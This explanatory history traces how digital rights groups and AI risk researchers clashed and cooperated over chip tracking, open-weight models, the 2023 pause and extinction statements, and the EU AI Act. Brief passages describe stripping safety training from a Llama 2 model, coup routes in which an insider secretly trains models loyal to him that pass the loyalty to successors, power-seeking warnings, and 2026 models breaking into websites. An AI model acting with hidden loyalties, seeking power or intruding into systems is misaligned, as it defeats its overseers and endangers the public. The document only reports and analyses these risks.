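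AI safety advocates who back the act say it would let the government approve more exports, because officials now have to choose between blocking sales and risking smuggling. They also say pings would not enable government surveillance. Others in the community want tougher rules. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman also objected to giving the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms, and expects AI to advance faster than some of the bill's deadlines.

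Much of the public opposition has come from industry. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

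Nvidia has also used the digital rights movement's history. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against back doors and remote off-switches in chips by comparing them to the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while officials held copies of the keys. EFF and the cypherpunks fought the plan, a researcher found a flaw in the chip, and the government eventually gave up. The comparison works better against off-switches than against location checks, which do not give anyone access to a user's data. Nvidia also had sales to protect. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing would have to use its own tool to verify chips' identity and location, so that BIS could audit them (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

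EFF, the ACLU, EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington digital rights group, do not seem to have taken a prominent public position on the act. These chips mostly belong to large companies, so privacy lawyers have no obvious victim to represent. Those lawyers might take more interest in an amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026. It would have the government study ways to verify whether anyone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Checking access could require information about the chip's users as well as its location.

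### Releases that nobody can recall

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A developer who later discovers that the model helps people make biological weapons cannot withdraw the copies or see who is using them. Safeguards within the model offer limited protection. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. People who worry about Bostrom's black balls would see publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model as a clear example.

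Digital rights groups have reason to value these releases because people who run a model on their own computers do not have to send private questions to a company, which might keep them or hand them to the police. Researchers can also examine the model without the developer's permission, and small organisations can adapt it to languages or purposes that large companies neglect. EFF's defence of Dan Bernstein's right to publish encryption code is a precedent, although a court might treat a model's billions of trained numbers differently from a program that somebody wrote.

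In February 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on open-weight models and received more than 300. Mozilla and CDT organised a letter in which civil society groups and academics stressed the benefits of openness for competition, research and security. They asked officials to judge marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what a wrongdoer could already do with a search engine or a closed model. The year before, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, had accepted that openness had brought great benefits, but argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly and that developers should assess the risks first.

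The two sides disagreed mainly about when to act. Evidence of a model's marginal risk is easiest to collect after its release, when it is too late to reverse the release. But officials who restrict models based on forecasts may suppress useful software to prevent harms that would never have occurred. In July 2024, NTIA recommended no immediate restrictions and advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act. The same disagreement was part of that year's fight over California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models.

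The next major dispute, in July 2026, was mainly about commercial rivalry with China. The Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models after Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came close to the best American ones. Officials alleged that its developers had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for such "theft". Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights on the grounds that competition prevented the gains from AI being concentrated in a few hands. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it opposed a ban.

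Mike Masnick, who won an EFF award in 2017, attacked both the proposed limits and Anthropic on Techdirt, his technology policy site. He argued that the limits would only encourage software developers elsewhere to build on Chinese models, and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that made open models good. His account is hostile, but Anthropic does sell access to closed models and has never released an open-weight one. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since people who run their own models need chips.

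### AI-enabled seizures of power

Some AI risk researchers had long considered surveillance part of the danger. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan warned that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely. He argued that past dictatorships had weakened partly because their citizens and officials could see freer, richer countries abroad, and that under a world government there would be no such countries. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a regime would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He therefore opposed world government, one of the two remedies that Bostrom later considered.

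Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) listed "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, ahead of war and misaligned systems. Dafoe wrote that lie detection, autonomous weapons, widespread sensors and people's digital footprints could shift power from the public to its leaders. In a note to his own paper, Bostrom raised a similar fear that a ruler with a centralised AI police force and robot workers might be able to kill much of the population without provoking a revolt or wrecking the economy.

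Rose Hadshar, who helped Bostrom with that paper's manuscript, wrote the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. They described three routes to a coup. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him, and those models could pass that loyalty on to the successors they help build, which governments and armies might then adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for hacking, propaganda and military planning.

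The danger from such a small group complicates the case for restricting AI. Limits that keep dangerous models from terrorists may also leave the most capable models with a few companies and the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted several institutions to share access to advanced systems so that the institutions could check one another, which would spread power without publishing the models' weights. An EFF lawyer might welcome those checks but ask why the public should depend on institutions to share access.

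Sanchez's objection to the cameras also applies to chip tracking. Inspectors could use a chip register to discover a secret project to train disloyal models, but a would-be dictator who controlled the register could use it to find every rival's data centre and shut it down. It therefore matters whether any one government could control the register alone.

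## 2020 to 2023: the public quarrel over present harms and extinction

AI ethics researchers and AI risk researchers began to quarrel in public in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made AI front-page news. Digital rights groups had mostly stayed out of arguments about superintelligence, but several now sided with the AI ethics researchers, with whom they had worked for years. They also objected when the British government organised a summit around dangers they did not work on.

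### Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs rarely misclassified light-skinned men, but the worst one misclassified about a third of dark-skinned women. The ACLU cited findings like these in its campaign against police use of face recognition.

Gebru went on to lead Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Late in 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper on language models or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google said it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru said the company had fired her. Google fired Mitchell two months later.

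*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* came out in March 2021. Gebru, Mitchell and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major argued that a language model strings together likely words without understanding them, and that readers would mistake its fluent text for thought. They also warned that companies were collecting too much text from the web for anyone to check. People harmed by prejudices in that text would have no way to trace the cause. Digital rights lawyers had long made a similar complaint about secret government files.

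### The pause letter

On 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause, and said governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to one quickly. According to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also called for a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of large amounts of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated media, audits, and liability for harm.

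Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the list later passed 30,000. Institute staff wrote the letter with advice from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked early.

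The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* as evidence of AI's risks, and the paper's four authors objected two days later. They agreed with several of the recommendations, including the one on watermarks, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they called the institute "longtermist" and associated it with a future of "radically enhanced posthumans" and trillions of digital people. Longtermism is the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the very distant future.

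DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, published the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The statement said that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and urged regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

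The institute replied the same day that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges" and listed bias, misinformation and damage to workers among the problems that deserved attention. The two groups held fairly similar views on policy, but they disagreed about whether to describe the danger as something machines might do or something companies were already doing.

### Marc Rotenberg's complaint about GPT-4

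Marc Rotenberg, a prominent digital rights lawyer, supported the pause and was among the first 25 people listed on the letter. He had co-founded EPIC and run it until 2020, and by then he was president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington nonprofit. On 30 March, the day after the letter appeared, CAIDP filed a complaint about GPT-4 with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers.

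Rotenberg wanted the FTC to require what the letter asked companies to do voluntarily. "What we need is a practical solution," he told Birnbaum and Ludlow in *OpenAI targeted in FTC complaint urging halt of GPT rollouts*. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) asked the commission to investigate OpenAI, stop further commercial releases of GPT-4 and make sure consumers were adequately protected.

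The FTC can act against a business practice as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. CAIDP took much of its evidence from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4's risks. OpenAI had acknowledged that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes, help people spread disinformation and perhaps identify private individuals. It had also written that more powerful models might make long-term plans and seek power and resources. CAIDP repeatedly pointed out that OpenAI had released the product "with full knowledge of these risks".

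This approach avoided the usual argument over whether an AI catastrophe was plausible. CAIDP only had to show that OpenAI had recognised several dangers and sold the model anyway, not that a model would ever seize power. OpenAI had even asked forecasters what might slow the race between AI companies, and their suggestions included delaying GPT-4 by another six months.

CAIDP conceded that existential risk was outside the FTC's authority, but noted that experts discussed it widely and quoted Russell's warnings about losing control. Within a few paragraphs, it cited both Gebru and Katja Grace, whom it described as a MIRI researcher, as supporters of slowing down. It also said that the call for a moratorium followed from Gebru's earlier work. Gebru and her co-authors rejected the moratorium letter the next day.

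Rotenberg's concern about losing control of AI had some precedent. CAIDP cited AI guidelines that privacy advocates had presented at a 2018 conference of data protection regulators in Brussels. Most of them covered familiar subjects such as fairness and transparency, but one required institutions to shut down an AI system if people could no longer control it. More than 70 organisations endorsed the guidelines.

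The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI in July 2023, days after CAIDP sent it more material, according to *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* (Logan, 2023). The timing doesn't prove that CAIDP caused the investigation, since private plaintiffs were also suing OpenAI. The commission never stopped the company from releasing models. EPIC, Rotenberg's old organisation, made its own complaint to the FTC about OpenAI in October 2024. It concentrated on privacy, security and business practices, and argued that OpenAI had not kept its promise of "safe and beneficial" AI (EPIC, 2024).

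### The extinction statement, and Bruce Schneier's second thoughts

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it when Goudarzi (2023) reported on it, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not call for a law, a pause or a regulator, so people who disagreed about those measures could sign it.

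Several people from the two communities' shared past signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. One was Martin Hellman, who helped invent the public-key cryptography that the cypherpunks relied on. Ray Kurzweil also signed, as did three of the largest donors to AI risk work: Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Vitalik Buterin.

Critics said the statement directed attention to the wrong danger. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a "rogue human" using AI could do anything feared from a rogue AI, and much sooner. They wrote that the greatest risk had usually come from people who controlled new technologies and used them to gain wealth and power, and that the AI executives who signed were very well placed to do this. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) complained that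 propaganda and bias got less attention as a result of the statement.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer on EFF's board, had signed too. Two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He explained that he had read the sentence as a comparison. He thought governments should spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". After headlines around the world announced that experts feared extinction, he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and resolved not to sign group statements.

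Schneier agreed with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan that AI was already doing more concentrated harm and that governments and companies could use it to undermine freedom. But he also worried about catastrophe from computers that control physical things, such as cars and weapons, because one flaw may let an attacker break into every machine of the same type at once. He expected to see new dangers "coming long before they get here". Finney and EFF's Jeremy Gillula had made much the same prediction.

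His retraction makes the number of signatures weaker evidence of support for any one view. Some signatories evidently meant that extinction was likely enough to plan for, while at least one meant only that AI deserved a serious budget. The retraction also shows why an EFF board member could work with AI risk researchers on security without accepting their central prediction.

### The letter on the Bletchley Park summit

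The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, focused on frontier models. It invited other governments, AI companies and researchers, but only a few civil society organisations. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the campaign group Connected by Data. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Access Now, Privacy International, Article 19, Amnesty International and Liberty among the signatories. The AI Now Institute, a research group well known in AI ethics, also signed, as did Mozilla and the main American union federation. Digital rights groups, AI ethics researchers and unions were now making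 the same demand.

They complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that many people already faced harms such as being fired by an algorithm or refused a loan because of their postcode. They asked for affected communities to have an equal say, and argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

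Several groups used stronger language in their own names. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, policy manager Abby Burke objected to an agenda of "future, apocalyptic risks" when British public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed people to error and bias. Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) warned against letting "speculative discourses" lead the summit, and criticised Sunak for promoting AI to catch benefit fraud. ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called on the government to halt and roll back mass surveillance.

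A few civil society groups did attend the summit. In a joint statement published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, they asked governments to regulate the full range of risks and pointed out that AI systems already affected pay, benefits and border controls. The 28 countries there signed a declaration that mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, but they agreed to focus their joint work on frontier AI.

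Being excluded probably did more to push digital rights groups towards AI ethics than any philosophical argument about superintelligence. Access Now had already left the Partnership on AI because civil society had too little influence there. At Bletchley Park, companies it distrusted discussed extinction while most of its allies were excluded.

### Two ways of persuading people

The summit letter described "being fired from your job by algorithm", which makes the reader the victim, and named "a handful of big tech companies" as the culprit. Human rights campaigners often write this way, but the style works badly for a permanent loss that has not happened yet.

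The extinction statement relies on a comparison with nuclear war and on the standing of its signatories, and it names neither a victim nor a culprit. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) stressed that the signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the two most cited computer scientists. The Bletchley Park letter's organisers stressed instead that their signatories represented tens of millions of workers. Technical expertise seemed to matter most when the subject was extinction, while speaking for those affected mattered most when it was hiring software.

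The two styles attracted different supporters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a sentence about a risk "from AI", but he could hardly have signed a letter blaming a few companies. Critics then treated his signature as evidence that the warning served his company. Risk researchers sometimes add to this distrust by giving extinction a percentage probability, which a litigator can't test the way they would test a witness's testimony.

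*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* calls this an "identity-based conflict". That fits the events of March 2023, when people who agreed about watermarks still denounced each other. A few effective altruists argued that the quarrel was a mistake because the same companies would be responsible for both kinds of harm, but they persuaded few critics.

### The case against the AI risk community

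Gebru's main argument is that discussing what "AI" might decide to do obscures human responsibility, because people stop asking who chose the training data, who reviewed violent material for low pay and who sold the product. Her own experience supports this. Google had removed two researchers, including her, who criticised language models, and that decision can be understood without a theory of superintelligence.

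Risk researchers can accept all this and still argue that companies may lose control of what they build. A company is responsible for a chemical leak that it failed to prevent, but investigators still need to know how the chemical behaves. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors' description of digital minds as "imagined" is also harder to defend now that models tested in 2026 have broken into other organisations' websites.

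The philosopher Émile Torres, once a longtermist, attacked the movements behind AI risk work. Torres and Gebru grouped seven of them under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper they argued that these movements inherited ideas from 20th-century eugenics and inspired the race to build AGI. Their best practical point was that AGI has no defined task, so nobody can test it the way engineers test a bridge. They recommended building systems for specific purposes.

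Torres told Popular Science, in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that longtermists had promoted AGI as a "messianic thing" and that this had persuaded billionaires to fund it. There is good evidence for part of this, that people who warned about the technology helped create the companies now building it. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

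The claims about eugenics are more mixed. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading eugenicist, and in January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996. But an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Hal Finney and Nick Szabo were Extropians too, and their membership does not discredit encryption. Many people who signed the extinction statement never belonged to any of the seven movements. Some risk researchers now want governments to stop companies building AGI, which Torres and Gebru should welcome.

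Meredith Whittaker links the criticism most directly to digital rights. She is president of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, and co-founded the AI Now Institute after years at Google. She argues that large AI models depend on data and computing power that a few companies acquired through surveillance-based advertising, so AI strengthens the surveillance business. She also argues that warnings about future superintelligence flatter these companies and encourage politicians to delay regulating them.

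Whittaker also criticised Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, for not supporting Gebru and others when they took risks inside the company. Hinton had said that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. That sounded to an AI ethics researcher as if some victims mattered less than others, though Hinton was comparing how large the two disasters could be.

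The reply to Whittaker is that most risk researchers ask for regulation now, and that AI companies have lobbied against some of the rules these researchers proposed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* argued that different AI risks often have the same remedies, such as legal liability for developers, and cited the AI Now Institute on this example. Whittaker's argument about surveillance is stronger. A developer could make its model perfectly safe by a risk researcher's standards and still train it on data that people never agreed to provide.

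### Testing the claim that extinction distracts

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025, they reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

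Hoes and Gilardi showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw headlines about immediate problems, such as bias, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

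A survey published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also suggests that people can worry about both. Of 1,004 likely voters in the United States, 73 per cent wanted protection for children from manipulative AI and 69 per cent wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proved it safe, so at least 42 per cent must have wanted both. The poll is weaker evidence because campaigners published it and probably chose the questions.

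The experiments' results may not apply to months of news coverage, because participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. A person can also be very worried about five things at once, while a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure what lawmakers, journalists or funders focused on, and the critics were mostly complaining about those people.

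The evidence about governments is mixed. In the United States, Senate leaders held nine private forums on AI in 2023. One dealt with doomsday scenarios, and others covered work, elections and privacy. In his executive order of 30 October that year, President Biden required reports on the safety of the largest models and told agencies to prevent discrimination. American officials do not seem to have dropped either subject to take up the other.

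Britain fits the critics' claim better. The Bletchley Park agenda gave clear priority to frontier AI, and the government set up an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. By then they were mainly interested in crime and national security, so fear of extinction only partly explains that decision.

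### AlgorithmWatch and Schneier since 2023

AlgorithmWatch set out its objections to AGI and longtermism in a 2025 position paper. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, made three main criticisms:

- People who treat AGI as inevitable turn a political choice into a fact that everyone else must plan around.
- Estimates of extinction risk look precise, but they come from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened.
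- A calculation that counts trillions of future people will always favour preventing extinction over protecting anyone's rights today.

The criticism of treating AGI as inevitable applies to Altman, who has said his company knows how to build it, but not to Yudkowsky, who is also cited. Yudkowsky's essay calls for governments to shut down AGI development, which would be pointless if AGI were inevitable.

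Their criticism of longtermism is sound, but the case for taking extinction seriously does not need future generations. If the chance of extinction were 1 per cent, expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive would be 80 million. If it were one in a million, they would be 8,000, and many other problems would deserve more attention. The dispute therefore depends on the probability. Müller and Spielkamp are right that no one has a reliable method for estimating it, but that does not justify assuming it is tiny.

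Müller and Spielkamp also suggested a route to disaster that risk researchers may neglect, in which governments violate human rights, democracy weakens and countries stop cooperating, until nobody could deal with an existential threat. They admitted that this needed more research, but it gives even researchers concerned only with extinction a reason to care about surveillance. AlgorithmWatch's own programme consists of assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights, testing chatbots' answers about elections and investigating working conditions and data centres.

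Schneier also continued to see AI mainly as a question of power. In the *New York Times* in September 2023, he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders divided the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors", who wanted to win a commercial or military race. Schneier and Sanders were most sympathetic to the reformers, who dealt with present harms. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), they argued that AI could either spread political power or concentrate it, depending on who controlled it.

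In October 2026 Schneier was due to discuss recent AI developments at Harvard with EFF's executive director, Nicole Ozer, under the title *How Much Should We Worry?* (2026). By then, his prediction that dangers would become visible early was only partly right. The 2026 break-ins did no lasting damage to humanity and served as a warning to everyone, but they came late.

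## 2021 to 2025: the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI bills

While the pause letter was causing conflict between AI ethics researchers and the Future of Life Institute, the institute was also lobbying the European Union. It had already signed two joint demands with digital rights groups there about the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Such cooperation was less common in California. AI safety groups sponsored a bill there in 2024 on the most powerful models, and the best-known digital rights groups mostly stayed out of the debate.

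### What each side wanted from the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, such as governments giving citizens a "social score", and required testing, records and human oversight for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing asylum claims. It would have let police use live face recognition in public places only to find certain victims, stop an attack or locate a suspect in a serious crime. The draft excluded military systems and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which fit badly into a law organised by use because people can use them for almost anything.

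EDRi's *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called for a ban on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) in public places, whatever its purpose. That November, EDRi and 119 other organisations published a longer list of demands in EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). They wanted bans on emotion recognition, on predicting who would commit crimes and on scoring migrants for risk. They wanted anyone using a high-risk system to have to publish an assessment of its effects on people's rights and enter it in a public register. They also wanted people affected to be able to demand an explanation and go to court, and called for an end to a wide exemption for AI in the EU's own large databases.

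Migration later became a separate campaign. In December 2022, Access Now, EDRi and two groups that work with migrants and refugees led a joint statement (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *163 civil society organisation call on EU*, 2022).

The Future of Life Institute began its EU work in 2021 with two people: Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, a policy researcher. In their *AMA*, a question session for effective altruists in January 2022, they said their priorities were to reduce the risk, including existential risk, from increasingly powerful AI and to regulate autonomous weapons. They chose to work on the AI Act because it was the first such law from a major regulator and others might copy it.

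Their main demand was that the law cover general-purpose models. By early 2022 the draft would have exempted them altogether. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, asked the European Parliament to make these systems meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). Two months later France, which was chairing the EU governments' negotiations, proposed including them in the law (Jones, 2022, *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*), though it later led the opposition to strict rules for them.

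Some of the Future of Life Institute's other demands could have come from a digital rights group. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) has chapters on whistleblowers, the public register and people's right to complain.

### Two joint demands, then separate campaigns

The institute co-signed EDRi's November 2021 statement. When an effective altruist asked whether people working on bias and discrimination were willing to cooperate, Brakel and Uuk pointed to that signature. They said that "despite some of the online polarisation", work on present and future dangers could go together.

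The clearest example of cooperation between the two communities came on 25 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, when ten organisations asked the European Parliament to put duties on the companies that build general-purpose AI systems. Eight were rights groups, including EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom. The other two were the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance.

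Open Future's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022) argued that the developer of an AI model should manage risks, check its data and test the system. Hundreds of products might use the same model, so a flaw in it would appear in all of them. A small company that built a chatbot on the model could not see how the developer had designed it and probably could not change it. The company would still have to provide human oversight and deal with dangers specific to its own product.

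The ten groups gave examples of systems that had spread extremist content, encouraged self-harm, shown bias against Muslims and revealed personal data, but did not mention extinction. The two communities could support the same tests without agreeing about superintelligence.

AI ethics researchers also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In April 2023, soon after Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had denounced the pause letter, she joined researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere in arguing that the Act must not exempt it. More than 50 people and organisations supported them, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

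By the summer of 2023, the Parliament had adopted much of both agendas, and final negotiations with the governments were about to begin. The two sides published separate demands. Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* concentrated on surveillance, policing, migration and access to public services. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) called for an EU AI Office, outside assessment of general-purpose systems and "know your customer" checks. Under these checks, a developer would ask business customers how they planned to use its model and cut off those who used it dangerously.

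Brakel and Uuk began their case with discrimination, then turned to chemical, biological and cyber weapons and harm from "technical alignment failures". For the outside assessments, they borrowed a procedure in the draft law for live biometric identification. EDRi opposed certifying those systems because it wanted them banned. The Future of Life Institute had signed the call for that ban in 2021, so the two groups differed in emphasis, but the difference shows how far their priorities had diverged.

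### The December 2023 negotiations

The two sides had different opponents. Interior ministries and police forces wanted exceptions to the bans on surveillance. Economy ministries worried about the rules for models, especially in countries with their own AI companies.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for voluntary codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most powerful models. They hoped to protect Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, European start-ups competing with American companies. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called this the "most difficult" subject in the talks, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

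Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, told Hendrix in *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (2023) that one of Mistral's co-founders was a former French minister with direct access to President Macron. He thought this access was more effective than anything the big American companies could do, because their opposition to a rule tended to unite politicians in favour of it.

The final talks began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the rules for models in the first 22 hours. They agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and extra ones for those that posed a "systemic risk". After a break, they spent much of Friday on police powers.

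Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published a text that the governments had put forward during the talks. They wanted to let police use biometric data to classify people by race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation if this had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. They also wanted live face recognition for a long list of crimes, from terrorism and murder to arson and smuggling cultural goods. Henning reported that Tudorache seemed to support the governments' demands for a time, while the other lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, opposed them.

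That Friday, 70 organisations and 34 experts urged the negotiators to refuse, writing in EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) that "no AI Act deal can be worth legitimising digital tools of oppression." EPIC, Marc Rotenberg, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini signed it, but the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society did not. Rotenberg, who had also signed the pause letter, was one of very few people to have supported both.

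Some evidence is consistent with the Parliament having accepted more police surveillance in exchange for rules on models, but none of it proves this. In January 2024 France was still trying to weaken the agreement. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that the French economy ministry disliked the rules for models, while the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for police. Those exceptions may have made it easier for France to accept a law that also regulated Mistral. France eventually voted for the law, but Germany and Italy had already dropped their opposition, so France had little hope of blocking it.

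The order of the talks makes a direct trade between the rules on AI models and those on policing less likely. Negotiators had already agreed on the rules for models when they turned to police use of AI. Bertuzzi also described the Parliament as united in wanting binding rules for models, so it is not clear that it had to give anything up to get them. But governments could have threatened to reopen the subject, because no part of such a deal is final until the whole deal is agreed. CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal* describes a different bargain, in which the Parliament got its bans in return for exempting military AI and letting police use biometric identification in certain cases. In that account, the Parliament secured some of the digital rights groups' demands by giving up others.

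The two sets of demands competed for time. The exceptions for police came up last, when negotiators were exhausted and under heavy pressure to announce a deal. Several of Bertuzzi's sources were so tired afterwards that they could not remember details they had discussed 12 hours earlier.

### Demands won, weakened and lost

The Act became law in 2024. The table compares the two sides' main demands with the first draft and the final text.

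| Demand | 2021 proposal | 2024 law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digital rights groups** | | | |
| Ban biometric identification in public places | Ban on live use by police, with three exceptions | Similar exceptions for live use, with tighter safeguards; police may search recorded video for suspects | Mostly lost |
| Ban emotion recognition | No ban | Ban at work and in education, but not in policing or migration | Weakened |
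| Ban predictive policing | No ban | Ban on predicting a person's crimes from profiling or personality alone; forecasts for places remain legal | Weakened |
| Ban the sorting of people by sensitive traits, such as race or religion | No ban | Ban on inferring such traits from biometric data, with some exceptions | Mostly won |
| Ban risk scoring of migrants | High-risk | High-risk, with police and migration entries in a non-public part of the register | Lost |
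| No national security exemption | Exemption for military systems only | Exemption for national security as well | Lost |
| Assess effects on rights | No such duty | Duty for public bodies and some companies | Partly won |
| **AI risk groups** | | | |
| Duties for general-purpose models | None | Documentation for most models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful | Won |
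| Outside assessment of those models | None | Not compulsory | Lost |
| "Know your customer" checks | None | None | Lost |
| An EU office for AI | A board of national authorities | An AI Office with power over general-purpose models | Won |

Rights groups had co-signed the demand for duties on AI model developers, so that success was partly theirs. They also won a ban on building face databases from photographs copied off the internet, as the American company Clearview AI had done.

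Reactions to the bans were still bitter. EDRi said the EU had taken steps to legalise live facial recognition in public for the first time. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* criticised a "two-tiered approach" that protected workers and pupils from emotion recognition but not migrants. The European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* noted that many police forces already used the place-based forecasts that the law still allowed. AlgorithmWatch welcomed the compulsory assessments of effects on rights but warned of major loopholes.

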